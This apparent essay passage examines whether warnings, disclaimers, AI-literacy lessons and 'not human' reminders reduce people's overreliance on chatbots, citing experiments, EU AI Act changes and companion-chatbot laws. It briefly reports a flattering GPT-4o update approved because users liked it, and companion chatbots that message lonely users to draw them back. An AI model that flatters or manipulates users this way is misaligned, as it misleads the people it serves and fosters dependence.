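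| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a warning | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Without a warning | 20 | 810 | 2.4% |

The user can now find most of the errors by checking 170 answers instead of 1,000. But the 20 errors without a warning look safer than before. In experiments with news headlines, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found that attaching warnings to some false stories made people more likely to believe the false stories that had none.

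### Effects on trust in right and wrong answers

A warning can do harm by making people reject good advice. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of students taking a quiz, found that students ignored correct suggestions from ChatGPT and answered wrongly in 46 of 315 conversations. They got an answer wrong by following an incorrect suggestion in only 13. The difference partly depends on how often ChatGPT was right, since students can't follow bad advice they never receive. But a warning that lowered these students' trust in all of ChatGPT's suggestions could easily have lost them more marks than it saved.

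*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared several warnings. In a randomised experiment, 400 people answered logic questions or estimated quantities in pictures, saw a language model's advice, and answered again. Some saw a general disclaimer, some saw the uncertain parts of the advice highlighted, and some saw the model's reasoning without its final answer. These measures made people rely less on wrong advice but also less on right advice, so they generally didn't make people's reliance more appropriate overall.

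The wording of a warning can make it more effective. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), which reviews this research, also describes an experiment in which explanations made people trust both correct and incorrect answers more, while links to sources helped them accept correct answers and reject incorrect ones.

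A model's explanation of its own answer may be as fluent and as wrong as the answer, so a reader who finds it persuasive still has no independent check. A link to a source allows one, but readers have to open it, and Reeves reported that only one in four ChatGPT users say they do.

### Acting on a warning

People's stated intentions are a poor guide to their behavior. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people said they would use AI for 33 percent of a set of tasks, but those given the choice used it for 47 percent. For the easy versions, such as simple arithmetic, the figures were 20 and 38 percent, and the researchers found no evidence that AI saved time or effort. Denecke and Gabarron's participants may likewise be less willing to see a doctor on a busy day than their survey answers suggest.

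Designers can make people think before they see an answer. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that researchers have tried delaying the AI's recommendation and asking users to decide first. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that such designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but that people gave the most effective designs the worst ratings. A company that chooses designs by user ratings would probably reject the most effective ones. OpenAI used similar reasoning when it approved the flattering GPT-4o update because users liked it.

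Knowing that a machine wrote something doesn't seem to protect people from persuasion either. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy, with a label crediting it to an AI, a label crediting it to a human expert, or no label. More than nine in ten of those who saw a label believed it, but the label had no significant effect on how much the argument changed their views. People may reasonably judge an argument by its content, but this result means that a label is a weak defence against manipulation.

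### What lessons can change

Brief instruction can fail in the same way as a general disclaimer. Brent Puppart and Jaan Aru (2025) randomly assigned some high-school students to read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it well. All the students then solved mathematical puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong. Across both groups, students followed wrong suggestions 52 percent of the time. Reading the text didn't significantly reduce this, but it made students ignore more correct suggestions.

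Practice may work better. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026), pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school took a two-hour workshop. They learned how language models produce text and how they fail, then practised judging answers and rewriting requests. Two days later they solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested request, half of which left out information the chatbot needed.

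| Result | Workshop group (76 pupils) | Comparison group (40 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a request with missing information | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a complete request | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete request | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The pupils who attended became more willing to question a poor exchange without becoming much more suspicious of good requests, which is what a literacy course should aim for. But their scores rose by only about one point, and they were not clearly better at telling good requests from bad ones. Their ratings of their own knowledge and attitudes didn't predict how well they did, so a school that judged its course by such ratings could be badly misled.

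Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils took the workshop but missed the test. If they were less keen on school than the others, their absence would make the workshop look more effective than it was. The workshop also didn't teach pupils to check facts against outside sources, so the study can't show whether they would notice a false claim in a fluent answer.

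Some courses teach students to read "laterally", as professional fact-checkers do, by leaving a website quickly and looking up what others say about it. Sam Wineburg and colleagues (2022) studied 499 American high-school students and found that those who had six lessons in this method improved more at judging online sources than those who had their usual classes. A chatbot's answer is harder to check this way because it may have no author or publisher to look up, so the reader has to pick out the claims that matter and search for each one. That is reasonable for a decision about medicine, but hardly anyone will do it for every answer.

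### People who know more about AI

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found in data from several countries and in six further studies that people who know less about AI are usually more willing to use it. ARF's *Lower AI Literacy Predicts Greater Receptivity to AI This Study Finds* explains that literacy here means objective knowledge about AI, and receptivity interest in having AI carry out tasks. The link wasn't due to less knowledgeable people thinking AI was more capable or more ethical. According to Tully and colleagues, these people were more likely to find AI magical and feel awe when it did something that seemed to need human qualities.

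This research didn't measure harm, and people who are willing to use a chatbot don't necessarily use it carelessly. But if the same pattern holds for chatbots on the market, the people most drawn to them will tend to be those least prepared to judge them. Companies also have a reason not to change this. Tully and colleagues suggest that firms could benefit from aiming their marketing at less literate consumers, and that explaining how AI works may make it less appealing.

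Knowing more about AI might itself make users overconfident. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, had 246 people use ChatGPT on 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test. On average, they answered 13 correctly but thought they had answered 16.5. People who rated their technical knowledge of AI more highly overestimated their scores by more. A second study offered 452 people a bonus for accurate estimates and found much the same.

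Literacy was only weakly linked to overestimation. The correlation was about 0.2 in both studies, so differences in technical knowledge accounted for only about 4 percent of the variation. Participants also rated their own literacy, and people who overrate their knowledge may simply overrate their test scores too. The second study does not show that ChatGPT caused the overconfidence, since people who worked without it overestimated their scores by 3.9 points, compared with 3.8 for those who used it.

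In both studies, people using ChatGPT scored slightly lower on average than ChatGPT did alone, so their own judgement didn't improve on its answers overall. Many pasted in the question and accepted the reply. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests in HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work well with these systems. That fits the results of the French workshop, where pupils learned how a model works and also practised questioning answers.

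### Reminding children that a chatbot is a machine

California's SB 243 requires companion chatbots to remind minors that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. New York also requires a reminder at the start of a conversation.

A reminder that a chatbot isn't human helps people who have mistaken it for a person, as a young child or an adult talking to a realistic voice might. A notice at the start is easy to add. But many people who become attached to a companion chatbot already know it isn't human. Linnea Laestadius and colleagues (2022) analysed online forum posts by users of Replika, a companion app. Some users described a dependence that harmed their mental health even though they knew they were talking to software.

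Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo have since argued that mandatory reminders could make matters worse. A lonely person who feels supported only by a chatbot may feel lonelier when reminded that nobody is there. This is plausible, but they infer it from research on loneliness and attachment, not from a trial of the reminders. Researchers could test it by randomly assigning consenting adults to receive reminders or not, then measuring their mood, how long they used the chatbot and how often they saw friends.

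The suggestion to take a break is a different kind of message, and gambling research offers some evidence on it. Michael Auer and colleagues (2014) studied an online slot machine that began showing players a message after 1,000 games in a row. The number of sessions that ended at that point rose from 5 to 45, still less than 1 percent of those that reached 1,000 games. Teenagers using chatbots may respond differently. Legislators who want shorter conversations could probably achieve more with a time limit that parents can set than with a message that teenagers can dismiss.

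### Remove, guard, then warn

Engineers who design machinery first try to remove a hazard, then guard people against whatever danger is left, and warn only about what remains. For a lawnmower, that could mean a design that can't throw stones, a blade that stops when the user lets go of the handle, and a label about keeping hands away. Removing a hazard protects everyone, including a child who can't read and an adult who isn't paying attention. A guard can break, or somebody can take it off. Warnings come last because they work only if people notice, read, understand and follow them.

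A company whose companion chatbot messages lonely users to draw them back can remove the hazard by dropping that feature. An agent that manages files has to be able to delete some of them, so its maker can add a guard, such as a backup and a request for confirmation. A warning is reasonable when a voter asks about a deadline, especially if the warning links to the state's election office.

Removing a hazard isn't always better than warning about it, because removal can also take away the benefit, as with a chatbot that refuses every medical question. A warning is appropriate when the remaining risk falls mainly on the reader, the reader can do something specific about it, and the company can't reduce the risk further without losing much of the benefit. Users also have to see the warning before they decide, so a sentence in the terms of service is seldom enough.

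A warning mostly shifts responsibility to the user when the company could have fixed the fault at a reasonable cost, or when the user can't act on the warning. When MIT Technology Review asked about the missing medical disclaimers, OpenAI pointed to its terms of service, under which users are ultimately responsible for how they use the answers. Few people will think of those terms when they ask about chest pain. Warnings can still help a company in court, as ChatGPT's did in the Walters case, and leaving them out can expose it to a claim for failure to warn.

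In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to prohibit companies from offering a system that foreseeably produces realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, if it lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent this reliably. A notice telling users not to make such images would be unlikely to meet that requirement. Requiring safeguards is sensible because the person depicted does not see a notice shown to users.

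### The duty to teach staff

The same regulation weakened the AI Act's rule on literacy. Article 4 originally required companies that provide AI systems, and organisations that use them, to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. They must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy of their staff", and of others who operate the systems for them, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The European Union cited the burden on smaller firms and complaints that strict obligations didn't suit every organisation.

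In *AI literacy*, Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says an organisation should consider what its staff already know, which systems they use and whom those systems affect. It doesn't need a certificate, a standard course or an AI officer. The regulator recommends keeping records, because a lack of literacy could count as a breach of a duty of care, particularly if somebody is harmed.

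The old wording was hard to enforce because nobody had defined "sufficient", but under the new wording an organisation can comply by running a course that changes nobody's behaviour. A hospital that wanted to do more than comply could put a few wrong summaries into a training exercise and count how many its nurses catch.

Article 4 also does little for the private users at the centre of this dispute. The Act's definition of a "deployer", reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, excludes personal, non-professional use. A bank must therefore support the AI literacy of staff who work with its chatbot, but Article 4 doesn't require it to teach its customers, or require a chatbot company to teach a teenager who uses its app at home. The article does direct the European Commission and member states to help organisations with the duty, and the amending regulation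 describes literacy as something to develop from school onwards.

### How far education can replace safer products

The best argument for education is that it doesn't depend on any one company. Someone who has learned to check medical claims can check those from ChatGPT, a search engine or an open-weight model that no regulator can recall. Education can also protect people who never use a chatbot, since phoning the bank before acting on a message is safer whether a person or a machine wrote it. It also respects users, because it helps them make their own decisions and leaves the product available to people who use it well.

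Educating users takes a lot of time, however. A two-hour workshop for a billion users would take two billion hours, or about a million years of full-time work, not counting the teachers' time. A company can correct a hosted model once and protect everyone who uses it. Education therefore makes more sense for skills that people need across many products than for a fault that one developer could repair.

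Lessons also help some people more than others. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2020) found that tips for spotting false news improved people's judgement in the United States and among highly educated Indians online, but had no measurable effect in a largely rural part of northern India. Schools can reach most children, but adults usually have to choose to take a course, and those who find AI magical may see no need for one.

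What people learn can fade. Rakoen Maertens and colleagues (2021) studied a game that teaches players to recognise the techniques of misinformation. Its effect lasted at least three months among people the researchers tested regularly, but largely disappeared within two months among those they didn't. Clerc and colleagues tested their pupils after two days, so nobody knows whether the new habits lasted longer.

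Chatbots also change faster than a school curriculum. Advice to look for spelling mistakes in a scam email or extra fingers in a fake photograph was useful in 2022 but is dangerous now, because people who rely on it can mistake a fake without those flaws for the real thing. Habits such as checking an important claim with an independent source should last longer, but they become harder to follow as more of the pages people check contain text from the same kinds of models.
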